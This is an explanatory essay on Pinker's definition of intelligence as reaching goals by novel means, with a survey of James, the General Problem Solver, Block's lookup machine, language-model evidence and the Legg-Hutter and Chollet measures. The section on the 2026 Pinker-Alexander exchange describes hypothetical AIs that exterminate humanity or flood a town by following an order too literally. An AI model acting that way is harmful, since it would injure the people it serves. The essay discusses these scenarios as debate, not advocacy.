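# Intelligence as reaching goals by novel means, and its many dimensions in machines

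## Pinker's definition and the two claims built on it

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard University, defines intelligence as "the ability to deploy novel means to attain a goal". A goal here is a state of the world that a system's behaviour works to bring about, whoever or whatever set it. The means are the steps the system takes to try to reach it, and they are novel when the system works them out for the case at hand instead of recalling them. A chess program has checkmate as its goal and moves as its means.

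Pinker attaches two claims to the definition. The first is that goals come from outside intelligence, so being clever does not by itself make a creature or a machine want anything in particular. The second is that intelligence is a collection of abilities with no single scale, so a machine can be strong in mathematics or language and weak in vision or movement. Neither claim follows from the definition alone. Someone could agree that intelligence means finding new ways to reach goals and still think that very intelligent systems tend to end up with certain goals, or that finding those ways depends mostly on one underlying ability.

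### The wordings, 1997 to 2022

In *How the Mind Works* (1997), a general account of human psychology, Pinker describes intelligence as the ability to "attain goals in the face of obstacles". The Atlas Society's *Steven Pinker, “Thinking Machines”*, a course page on the book's second chapter, quotes the full definition, which also requires the decisions that get the system past the obstacles to rest on "rational (truth-obeying) rules". A marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom every time, but it fails the first requirement because a wall in its way would stop it. A lottery winner who picked her children's birthdays has beaten very long odds, but she fails the second because she didn't use a rule that tracks the truth. Later in the book, Pinker restates the definition with "knowledge of how things work" in place of the rules.

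In *So How Does the Mind Work?* (2005), Pinker also suggested in passing that "deriving new accurate beliefs from old ones in pursuit of a goal" was not a bad definition of intelligence. This version omits obstacles and relies entirely on the truth-preserving step from old beliefs to new ones.

Pinker was using the phrase "novel means" by the mid-2010s. Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), an excerpt from a press article published that May, quotes an earlier piece in which he uses it. The phrase also appears in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), his book on human progress, which Popular Science excerpted as *We’re told to fear robots*. *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, his essay in the 2019 collection *Possible Minds*, repeats the book's sentence word for word.

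The change from overcoming obstacles in the 1997 wording to using novel means in the 2018 wording is bigger than it looks. An obstacle often forces a system to find a new method by blocking its usual one, but obstacles and novelty don't always go together. A fire crew that drills every week gets past plenty of obstacles with rehearsed methods, so it is intelligent by the 1997 wording but doubtfully so by the 2018 one. Blind trial and error that happens upon a new method is intelligent by the 2018 wording, which doesn't require the method to come from reasoning, but doubtfully so by the 1997 one.

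The next version came out of an argument over large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Aaronson recounts in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* (2022) that in June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus were disputing whether ever larger versions of these programs would eventually do all the intellectual work that people do. Pinker and several others debated the question by email. For anyone who wanted a definition of intelligence in terms of mechanism, he suggested "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment".

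He then explained each part of the phrase. Using information means performing computations that embody the laws governing the world: logic, cause and effect, and statistical regularities. This brings back the rational rules of 1997 in a wider form. Attaining a goal means doing as well as possible on several goals at once, since they trade off against one another. The environment, which is new to the definition, means the circumstances in which a system pursues its goal and the rules that determine what works there. Pinker illustrated this with basketball. The same play can be smart under professional rules and stupid under college rules, and any play that helps a team win is stupid if the team is trying to lose on purpose.

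The 2022 wording leaves out "novel", so a system could count as intelligent for applying memorized knowledge to a familiar task. This matters for language models, which have absorbed more text than anyone could read, because it is often hard to tell which answers they worked out and which they had more or less memorized. The wording is also very close to Pinker's definition of rationality in his book *Rationality* (2021), "the ability to use knowledge to attain goals", which leaves little to separate a rational system from an intelligent one. Pinker may well have thought of all these definitions as loose variants of one idea, and they all mention goals. Still, whether a particular machine qualifies can depend on which variant a reader uses.

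### The theory of mind behind it

All the wordings presuppose that a lump of matter can have knowledge and goals. Pinker explains how it can with the computational theory of mind. In this theory, knowledge is information, meaning patterns in matter or energy that are systematically related to states of the world. Reasoning is computation, meaning physical operations that turn some of these patterns into others while preserving those relations, so that accurate old beliefs yield accurate new ones. Purpose is control, in which the system detects a gap between the current state of the world and a goal state and acts to shrink it.

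A car's navigation program is a simple example of all of this. Its map is a pattern of stored bits that corresponds to real roads. Its route-finding procedure turns the map and the car's position into a list of turns, which lead to the destination if the map is accurate. The program keeps comparing the car's position with the destination the driver typed in, and it computes another route when the driver misses an exit.

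Pinker credits these ideas to several founders of the computer age. Claude Shannon and Warren Weaver explained communication in terms of information, Alan Turing and John von Neumann explained reasoning in terms of computation, and Norbert Wiener, who founded the study of feedback and called it cybernetics, explained purpose in terms of control. An earlier source is Thomas Hobbes, whose line "Reasoning is but reckoning" Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, calls one of the great ideas in human history.

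Pinker uses "computation" for more than what a laptop does. He also counts slide rules, networks that do many things in parallel, and systems whose physical quantities stand for degrees of probability. The theory denies that thinking needs an immaterial soul or some property that only nerve tissue has.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who named the theory and defended it for decades, thought Pinker had stretched it too far. In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), he pointed to abduction, or inference to the best explanation. When people guess why a friend is late, for example, almost anything they know could be relevant. A Turing machine, the imaginary device Turing used in his proofs, reads one symbol at a time, and Fodor argued that a mind built that way could never consider its beliefs as a whole. Pinker answered that nobody had proposed that the mind has the architecture of a Turing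 machine. He added that Fodor was judging computers by what scientists have collectively achieved over millennia, which is much more than ordinary common sense can do.

The reply about architecture is convincing because Pinker's notion of computation is broader than the one Fodor attacked, but the reply doesn't remove the difficulty. To find novel means of reaching a goal, a system has to pick out, from everything it knows, the few facts that bear on a problem it has not met before. According to the computational theory, some physical process does this, but the theory doesn't specify which one.

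By 2019 Pinker was calling artificial intelligence an "existence proof" of the theory. A few pages later he described the AI systems of the day as idiots savants, with little ability to do anything outside the problems their makers designed them to solve. These two claims are easy to reconcile only if intelligence has separate parts, so that a machine can have one without the rest.

### Two claims and the fear they answer

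Pinker had argued long before, on other grounds, that intelligence comes in pieces. The computational theory doesn't require this, since a mind that ran on one general-purpose learning procedure would be just as computational as one made of specialised parts. In the 2005 paper he lists specialisation as a separate theme alongside computation and evolution. He holds that human intelligence consists of faculties for reasoning about space, number, probability, logic, physical objects, living things, artifacts and other minds. He compares these faculties to the organs of the body, which share tissues and work together, rather than to separate chips on a circuit board. By 2018 he was calling intelligence "a contraption of gadgets", meaning software modules that each hold knowledge of how to pursue certain goals in certain domains. In 2022 he concluded that there are as many intelligences as there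 are goals and environments.

The claim about goals is more closely tied to the computational theory. Pinker writes that "being smart is not the same as wanting something." If reasoning and control are different kinds of process, a designer can change a system's goal without changing how it reasons, just as a driver can enter a new address without changing how the navigation system plans routes.

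Pinker makes both claims to answer a fear about AI, and he sets out the reasoning behind it before he attacks it. People who hold this fear argue that humans have used their greater intelligence to domesticate or exterminate animals, and that technologically advanced societies have done much the same to less advanced ones. They expect a future AI to be more intelligent than people and so to do this to us. They also argue that nobody will be able to stop it, because it will think millions of times faster than we do and use its intelligence to make itself more intelligent still.

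The claim about goals is an objection to the step from more intelligence to conquest. Pinker argues in Popular Science that human reasoning comes with a wish to dominate rivals and amass resources because human brains are a product of natural selection, which is competitive. A designed system need not share that history. It could as easily resemble the shmoos of the comic strip *Li'l Abner*, who use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat. The claim about scale is an objection to an earlier step. If intelligence is not one quantity, it is unclear what it would mean for a machine to have more of it overall.

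Pinker's doubts here concern two concepts, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI usually means an AI system that can do most cognitive tasks about as well as people, though definitions differ. Pinker called the concept "barely coherent" in 2018. In 2022 he complained that most accounts of it are either circular ("smarter than humans in every way", which leaves "smarter" unexplained) or mystical, describing a power to solve any problem. Superintelligence means a system that greatly exceeds people in virtually all cognitive domains of interest. Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, notes that the word has no precise definition, and its usage varies. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, for example, includes self-improvement in the definition, which concerns how such a system would develop rather than what it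 could do. None of these definitions requires omniscience. Pinker is right that no machine could be all-knowing, but most people who use these terms mean something weaker than that.

Pinker answers a second fear, that a machine with no wish for power could still cause disaster by following an order too literally. Told to keep the water behind a dam at a certain level, for example, it might flood a town. He replies that choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals and working out what a speaker meant are themselves intelligence, not extras that engineers might forget to install. This is in slight tension with the claim that goals are entirely separate from intelligence, since a system that weighs its goals against one another and interprets the ones it receives has some influence on what it ends up pursuing.

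### Language models and the exchange of 2026

When Pinker wrote *Enlightenment Now*, the AI systems in the news captioned photographs and played Go. The argument is now mostly about large language models. Each is a neural network, a very large set of numbers that are adjusted in training until the network predicts text well. GPT-3, the model under discussion in 2022, had learned from half a trillion words, which Pinker estimated to be about 10,000 years of continuous speech. He compared this with the roughly three years a child needs to get pretty good at talking. Later models also run as agents, which carry out long tasks step by step with tools such as web browsers and code. Singal describes programmers who have stopped writing programs and now supervise agents that write them, some of which create subagents.

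Researchers compare these systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark score is evidence of capability, meaning what a system can do under stated conditions, but the score alone does not show whether the system completed the tasks by novel means.

Pinker's forecasts about such machines have held up badly. In 2019 he wrote that AI worked only where no stepwise or abstract reasoning was necessary. When asked in 2022 whether each larger GPT would avoid the blunders of the one before, he said that perhaps it would, but he doubted it. He has since admitted that he underestimated how capable language models would become, according to *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a report published on 29 September 2026 by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

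The report concerned *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), part of a public quarrel that had begun nine days earlier. On 20 September Alexander, a psychiatrist who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, in which a superintelligent AI exterminates humanity, challenged Pinker on X to a public debate. Pinker declined in the letter on 26 September, writing that formal debates are a spectator sport and no way to find out what is true. He stood by his view that most of the doom scenarios are preposterous, including the one in which an AI turns human bodies into paper clips.

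Alexander (2026) replied to Pinker on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He began with Pinker's objection that people who fear AI treat intelligence as a quantity of power, whereas any intelligent system is a mechanism good at some problems and not others. Alexander answered that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that a future GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will pass people. He said he needed nothing more philosophical than that. He also went through Pinker's doubts about earlier models, and noted that GPT-4 had no trouble with the simple sums that GPT-3 could not do.

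Alexander's answer addresses the claim about scale but not the claim about goals. The record of failed doubts is embarrassing for Pinker as a forecaster, but it does less harm to his theory, because in 2022 he had added that even avoiding every blunder would not bring GPT closer to general intelligence. It is fair to ask whether that was foresight or a way of making the view impossible to refute.

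Pinker returned to the subject at much greater length on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), which opens with the extermination scene from *AI 2027* and traces his scepticism to the 2018 book. Four days later, the podcast host Michael Shermer released an interview with him, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up* (Shermer, 2026). The episode's description lists among its questions whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power and what "superintelligence" means.

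## What makes a means novel

The psychologist William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), compared iron filings with Romeo. Filings near a magnet fly straight to it. If a card covers the poles, the filings stay pressed against it, even though a short detour round its edge would bring them to the magnet. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet when nothing is in the way, but if a wall separates them, he climbs it or finds another way round. Pinker borrowed the comparison for *How the Mind Works*.

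James drew a criterion for intelligence from it. The filings follow a fixed path and reach their end only by luck, whereas for the lover "it is the end which is fixed" and the path can vary without limit. We can therefore test for intelligence by changing the conditions and seeing whether the outcome changes or only the path. Air bubbles rising through water stay trapped under an inverted jar, so the obstacle changes where they end up. A live frog under the same jar explores, swims back down and comes out under the rim, so the obstacle changes its behaviour but not where it ends up.

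James's criterion is broader than it first seems. Physiologists of his day put acid on the right knee of a headless frog, and its right foot wiped the acid off. When they amputated that foot, the frog would often wipe with the left one. Two of James's contemporaries, Pflüger and Lewes, took this as a sign of purpose in the spinal cord, since the trigger for one barrel of a shotgun doesn't fire the other barrel when its own is empty. James reported the argument without endorsing it. A simpler explanation is that the frog has two wiping reflexes, and the second starts when the acid keeps stinging. Such a frog would meet James's criterion of a fixed end and varying means without having worked anything out. It would fail Pinker's, which also requires the means to be new.

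### Means-ends analysis

James described intelligent behaviour as an observer sees it. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1959), in *A General Problem-Solving Program for a Computer*, showed how a machine could produce some of it, using a program they called the General Problem Solver (GPS). In their account, a solver has a problem when it wants some state of affairs and doesn't immediately know how to attain it, so if the solver can recall how, it doesn't have a problem.

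GPS works with objects, such as chess positions or logical formulas, and operators, which turn one object into another. Its main method, means-ends analysis, goes like this:

1. Compare the current object with the desired one and pick out the most important difference.
2. Find an operator that affects that kind of difference.
3. Check whether the operator can act on the object as it stands. If it can't, treat "make the operator usable" as a smaller problem and go back to step 1 with that.
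4. Apply the operator, compare the result with the goal, and repeat until no difference remains.

The program drops a subgoal that is no easier than the goal it was supposed to serve, and looks for another operator. It will also introduce a minor difference in order to remove a major one. James's frog does something similar when it swims down, away from the air, to get round the rim of the jar.

Newell and colleagues illustrated the method with a parent who wants to take a child to nursery school in a car that won't go. Spector, in *Planning*, a set of lecture slides, puts their example beside a later version of the procedure, in which each action comes with a list of what it needs and what it changes. In that format the parent's options might look like this:

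| Action | Needs | Makes true |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to school | Child at home; car runs | Child at school |
| Have the garage fit a battery | Garage knows about the car | Car runs |
| Phone the garage | Phone at hand | Garage knows about the car |

The planner starts from the goal, "child at school", and looks for an action that would achieve it. It finds driving. Driving requires a car that runs, and the car doesn't, so "car runs" becomes a goal. A new battery would achieve that, but the garage has to know about the car first. A phone is at hand, so the planner can start by calling the garage, then work back up the chain to get the battery and drive. If the phone is dead too, this planner can't find a plan. If someone adds "walk to school" to the table, a planner that can try alternatives, as GPS does, will find a plan that doesn't use the car.

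In one of the logic problems that Newell and colleagues report, GPS had to turn "R and (if not P, then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". It generated sixteen goals and subgoals, abandoned one operator that didn't help, and found a three-step derivation. The programmers had supplied twelve rules of logic and a table showing which rules affect which differences, but not the derivation, which was a new arrangement of existing pieces. Romeo, likewise, presumably knew how to climb before he climbed the wall to reach Juliet. A novel means doesn't have to be made from nothing, because no means is.

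### A wasp, a thermostat and natural selection

A thermostat has one means, switching the heating on. If the boiler breaks, the thermostat keeps signalling to it, just as the filings keep pressing against the card.

The digger wasp's failure is more interesting because its routine is so elaborate. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre watched a wasp drag a paralysed cricket to the mouth of her burrow, go in to inspect, and come back out to pull the cricket inside. When Fabre moved the cricket a short distance away during the inspection, she dragged it back to the entrance and went down to inspect again. He repeated this about forty times, and she never took the cricket straight in. Philosophers and computer scientists have since used the story as the standard example of behaviour that only looks clever. But the philosopher Fred Keijzer's *The Sphex Story* (2013) points out that most of them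 omit what happened when Fabre tried the same thing on another colony. After two or three rounds, those wasps skipped the inspection and pulled the cricket in. The first wasp fails the criterion, but the later ones arguably pass a modest version of it.

Natural selection has the opposite problem. It has produced new means, such as eyes, wings and echolocation, but it has no fixed end. Fish that colonise dark caves, for example, lose their eyes over many generations rather than evolving another way to see. The spread of genes isn't much of a goal either, because whichever genes spread are the ones selection favoured, so no outcome would count as failure. Engineers who borrow the method supply a goal themselves. They have a program produce random variants and keep the ones that score best on a target they have chosen, so the search can fail.

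### Block's lookup machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine to show that good answers aren't enough for intelligence. A large, clever team writes down every conversation that two parties could type in an hour in which one party's contributions are all sensible. The team might write the replies a particular person would give, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. The machine stores the list. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that start with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. After the judge answers, it finds the conversations that start with those three sentences and prints the fourth sentence from one of them.

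Block's machine, which has all its replies stored in advance, could chat for an hour as sensibly as a person, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of that pun for that exact conversation. Block compares the machine to a man who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once but is only passing each one's moves to the other. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. The machine also fails to count as intelligent under Pinker's definition, which requires novel means, because every reply existed before the conversation began.

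In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, Hanoch Ben-Yami argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. Questions about the news might expose the machine, because the team finished the list before the conversation began. Block had already answered this objection, saying that Robinson Crusoe would be just as ignorant of recent events and that ignorance isn't stupidity.

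The more natural objection is that nobody could build Block's machine. Block starts from a guess that there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful twenty-word sentences. At a hundred sentences an hour, that gives 10<sup>1500</sup> possible hour-long conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, so the machine only has to be logically possible. That is a fair reply about the concept, but the number matters a great deal for real machines, because a system too small to store the answers has to get them some other way. Newell and Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avert this kind of explosion in the number of possibilities.

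Block's second example is harder to reconcile with Pinker's definition. A computer works out what you would say by calculating the path of every particle in your body, and it could go on doing so for years. Nobody stored its answers in advance, so the requirement of novelty doesn't exclude it. But Block is inclined to deny that this machine is intelligent either, because it is calculating trajectories and not thinking about the question. Anyone who shares his intuition must want more from intelligence than new means to a goal, and Block admits that he can't say exactly what else is needed.

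### New to whom?

A means can be new to the system that uses it, new to the people who designed the system, or new to the world. In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden similarly separated creative ideas that are new to the person who has them from those that nobody has had before.

Chess programs show how far apart these can come. In 2017 the company DeepMind had a program called AlphaZero learn chess by playing against itself, starting with nothing but the rules. It arrived at the Queen's Gambit and other openings that people had known for centuries. They were new to AlphaZero and old to everyone else. An endgame tablebase is the reverse. This is a file that gives the right move for every position with only a few pieces left on the board, and its makers compute it by working backwards from checkmate. Some of its forced wins run to more than 500 moves, which no person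 had ever played or planned. A program that reads its next move from the file may be playing something new to its designers and new to the world, and it is still just looking it up. (Block's remark about crediting the programmers doesn't work here, because they never thought of the move. If anything deserves credit, it is the calculation that filled the file.)

For a chess program's move to count as a novel means, the program must have worked it out from the current position, and the move must help it win. The fact that no person had played the move before proves little by itself. Within a few dozen moves, most games reach a position that has never come up before, and a program moving at random would reach one too.

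For Pinker's definition to work, a means must be new to the system that uses it. If it had to be new to the world, a girl who works out for herself how to find the area of a triangle would show no intelligence, because the Egyptians had already found it. If it had to be new to the designers, the definition would not apply to people, since nobody designed them, and a machine's intelligence would depend on how much its makers foresaw. Block grants the point about designers, saying that if engineers build a machine that can learn and solve problems, the intelligence it shows is its own, just as ours is our own even though our parents had a lot to do with it.

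### The trouble with experts

By this definition, a student who puzzles out a heart condition from a textbook is exercising intelligence because the method is new to him. Awkwardly, a cardiologist who recognises the condition at a glance is not, because she has rehearsed her method thousands of times. After ten more years of practice, the student will presumably no longer need intelligence for the task either. James wrote that actions which began in conscious intelligence, such as playing the piano, can become so automatic that people seem to perform them without thinking.

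The best reply is that the definition concerns an ability, which people keep even when they don't need it. The cardiologist worked out or learned her routine at some point and can still depart from it, whereas Fabre's first wasp couldn't depart from its own. If a patient's heart is on the right side of the chest, she will notice that the usual reading doesn't fit and start to reason.

In *Problem Solving and Learning*, the psychologist John Anderson (1993) describes a mechanism that supports the first half of this reply. He accepted means-ends problem solving as a general description of human thought, but argued that it had to be extended to explain why people get better with practice. In his theory, the basic units of skill are production rules, which pair a type of situation with something to do in it, and each rule has a strength. In a theory like this, routines come from earlier problem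 solving.

The reply doesn't fully remove the oddity. Much of what people admire in experts is quick recognition of the right method, which Pinker's 2018 wording, unlike his 2022 wording, doesn't count as intelligence in itself. Someone can be very skilled in a field and rarely need to think, so it may be best to accept that skill and intelligence are different, as the AI researcher François Chollet assumed in the measure of intelligence he proposed in 2019.

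### Do language models only recombine?

A means can be novel even if all its parts are familiar. The General Problem Solver (GPS) recombined twelve rules, and every English sentence recombines words its speaker already knew. The common objection that large language models merely recombine their training text would therefore apply to GPS and human speakers too. The better question is whether a model can combine familiar pieces in a way it hasn't met before because the goal requires it.

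Language models are far too small to be Block's machine, which would have to hold 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations. GPT-3 had 175 billion adjustable numbers. But Block also described a hybrid that stores fewer conversations and adds tricks like those in a well-known program by Joseph Weizenbaum, which imitated a psychiatrist by spotting key words such as "father" and swapping "you" for "I". A sceptic can say that a language model is a vast hybrid of this kind, with so many fragments and tricks that people rarely notice where they are joined.

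Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, found evidence for the sceptic. The team trained small models from scratch on invented puzzles so that it would know exactly what the models had seen. A typical puzzle gave a string of letters and asked for a sequence of operations, such as moving each letter a set number of places through the alphabet or shifting the letters along the string. The models wrote out their intermediate steps and did very well on sequences like those in training. When the team combined the familiar operations in ways the training had left out, performance collapsed, and the models sometimes wrote fluent reasoning that didn't lead to the right answer. The result is clean, but it is weak evidence about the largest systems, because a small model trained on one narrow family of puzzles has little chance to learn anything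 general.

The evidence on the other side comes from problems whose answers nobody knew. A method that nobody had found can't have been in the training text, so it is useful evidence here, even though the definition doesn't require a means to be new to the world. Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, described a system in which language models propose changes to a computer program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions go back to the models to be changed further. One goal was to multiply two grids of numbers, each four rows by four columns, with as few multiplications as possible. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two grids with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice reduces the total for the larger grids to 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found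 a method of the same general kind that takes 48 and works for complex numbers.

The language models' variations weren't blind. The results got worse when the team used only a smaller language model, and the choice of model shouldn't have mattered if the test alone explained the results. But the loop does resemble natural selection with a target set by an engineer, and enough blind variation might have reached 48 eventually, so it's fair to ask how much of this the language models did.

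The AlphaEvolve result is hard to reconcile with the view that language models can never contribute to a novel means, but the letter puzzles give reason not to assume they will whenever the pieces are familiar. A model might pass in programming, where it has practised on a vast range of problems, and fail on a toy task that a patient child could do. AlphaEvolve passes as a whole system, in which the engineers chose the goal, the test kept the search directed at it, and the language models supplied most of the ideas for reaching it.

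## How formal definitions measure goals and novelty

By Pinker's definition, a chess champion and a toddler who has just worked out how to open a gate both show intelligence, but the definition doesn't provide a way to measure how much. Computer scientists have tried to measure it. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, focused mostly on goals and proposed adding up how well a system reaches them across every environment a computer could simulate. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills, which puts most of the emphasis on novelty.

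### Adding up success over every environment

Legg and Hutter summarized existing definitions of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program, a dog or a person.

They picture the agent and its environment taking turns. The environment sends an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up in a toss of two coins, and wins a dollar when it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will eventually notice and change its guess.

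The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, but the reward can depend on anything, such as winning at chess or getting out of a maze. Animal trainers use treats in much the same way, because a dog can't follow an explanation of what the trainer wants.

The agent's score is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent. Formally, it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
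- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose rewards add up to at most 1, so V lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some particular computer, which they call the reference machine.
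- 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the weight of the environment in the total. Every extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ means that we add up the results for all the environments a computer could simulate, of which there are infinitely many.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

Legg and Hutter couldn't weight infinitely many environments equally, so they gave simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, an intelligence test might include the question of what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Because simple environments get more weight, agents that expect simple patterns do better on average.

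*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor, and the appeal does have a gap. The razor helps us choose between explanations of the same data, but it doesn't follow that success in a simple environment is worth more than success in a complicated one. Most of the environments people care about are complicated.

### How the choice of machine changes the ranking

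Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. Agent A does very well in the simplest one and badly in the other two. Agent B does fairly well in all three.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | A's expected reward | B's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Third | 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

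A's score is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 + 0.03125 × 0.1, or about 0.241. B's score, calculated the same way, is about 0.234. A, the specialist, therefore scores slightly higher, even though its average reward over the three environments is only 0.37 and B's is 0.63.

Legg and Hutter did not intend their measure to favour specialists. By their reckoning, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, gets a very low score. Chess carries little weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe, and Deep Blue can't do anything else. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards would score higher. Agent A wins only because its speciality happens to be the simplest environment.

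But what counts as simplest depends on the reference machine. If a programming language had a built-in command for chess, a program for chess could be one word long. Suppose that on a different machine the first environment takes 3 bits to describe and the second takes 2. A's score falls to about 0.141 and B's rises to about 0.259, so B is now well ahead even though neither agent has changed its behaviour.

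Legg and Hutter admitted that the ranking could shift in this way, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as people used simple reference machines. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that if the choice of machine is unrestricted, any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing, can score as close as you like to the maximum on some reference machine.

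The proof uses weights chosen to favor an agent that does nothing. It starts with an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent does nothing, but gives no further reward once the agent does anything else. The reference machine is chosen so that this environment has a very short program and therefore dominates the total. Any agent that explores loses almost all its reward there, so the idle agent scores near the top.

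Rigged weights can also make an excellent agent score badly. Hutter had earlier defined an ideal agent called AIXI, which no real computer could run. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it assumes the same weights used to calculate the score. Leike and Hutter showed that if it assumes rigged weights instead, its score can fall almost to the minimum.

The choice of machine usually matters little in this branch of mathematics. One machine can run another's programs with the help of a translator, so switching machines adds at most the translator's length to any complexity. But each added bit halves the weight, so even a ten-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of about a thousand. A system that only makes predictions can recover from that, because it sees its mistakes. But an agent that wrongly assumes some action will be disastrous never tries it, so it never discovers the error.

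The natural repair is to allow only reasonable machines, for example by requiring a short translator between the chosen machine and an ordinary one. Leike and Hutter reply that somebody would then have to choose the ordinary one. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) partly answers this by stating that any family of machines well suited to learning must exclude those that can produce arbitrary weights. This rules out some machines but doesn't determine which one to use.

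The rigged machines are bizarre, and Legg and Hutter found that sensible choices of machine made little difference to the ranking of simple agents. Still, somebody has to decide what counts as simple, and that decision sets how much weight each environment gets in the score. No program can compute K in general, so anyone who wants a score has to estimate the score from a sample of environments.

The formula doesn't include novelty. Leike and Hutter point out that a program could do well just by memorising AIXI's first moves, as long as it stored enough of them that later rewards hardly mattered. This program would be a version of Block's lookup machine that stores actions instead of conversation, and its table would also be impossibly large. Legg and Hutter accept that such a program could do well, since they don't care how an agent works internally.

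### Why Chollet doesn't count skill

Chollet thinks that measures of performance leave out where the performance came from. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it brilliantly must have learned it, and we can safely infer that she could learn plenty of other things. The inference fails for a machine, because its makers can produce the skill by writing their own knowledge into it, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or by giving it a vast amount of practice.

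He illustrates the second way with a program that stores situations from a game, each with a good response. In a new situation, it looks up the most similar one and copies the response. The program can barely generalise, but with unlimited practice data it could master any video game. Its skill would be a poor guide to how it would cope with anything unlike its data.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over some range of tasks, relative to its priors (the knowledge it starts with) and its experience (the practice it gets). If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same practice on an unfamiliar task, the one that ends up better at it is more intelligent.

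To make this exact, he separates the intelligent system from the "skill programs" it produces. A procedure that trains neural networks to play games is an intelligent system, and a finished network that plays one game is a skill program. During training, the system produces a program, gets feedback on the program's performance, and revises its own state. In the test, the final program faces new situations without further help from the system, and its skill is its average score.

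Some tests demand much more than others. If the test looks just like the practice, a program that fits the practice will pass. Chollet captures the difference with a quantity he calls generalization difficulty:

GD = H(S | T) / H(S)

S is the shortest program that does well enough in the test, and T is the shortest program that does perfectly in training. H(S) is the length of S, and H(S | T) is the length of the shortest program that can produce S given T. Suppose S is 1,000 bits long. If T already passes the test, turning it into S takes almost no extra bits, and GD is close to 0. If turning T into S takes another 900 bits, GD is 0.9. GD would be high, for example, if a player could solve all the practice mazes by always turning left, but this failed in the test mazes.

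In Chollet's measure, a system scores higher for mastering tasks with high generalization difficulty, and lower if it needed a lot of prior knowledge or practice. The measure depends on program lengths, so it has some of the same trouble with reference machines as Legg and Hutter's, and nobody can compute it exactly either.

Chollet's measure depends on someone choosing the range of tasks and how much each is worth, so he doesn't claim that it is universal. He chooses tasks that matter to people. He thinks human intelligence is quite specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of dots, for example, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest route. He therefore rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to put every possible mind on one absolute scale.

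Legg and Hutter argued against building efficiency into the definition of intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they wrote, we wouldn't call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. That is a good argument about computing power, but Chollet is mainly concerned with how much practice a system needs to learn. In that respect the two measures are more similar than they seem, because an agent that learns quickly usually collects more reward and so also scores higher on Legg and Hutter's measure.

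Legg and Hutter disagree with Chollet mainly about prior knowledge. If a machine came with an excellent understanding of physics and used it to solve new problems, Legg and Hutter would give it full credit, while Chollet would mark it down for the knowledge it started with. Chollet's approach seems better for predicting how a machine will cope with something its makers didn't foresee. It is worse as an account of what people ordinarily mean by intelligence, and *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions whether intelligence in that broad sense reduces entirely to efficient learning.

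### What an ARC-AGI-3 game asks

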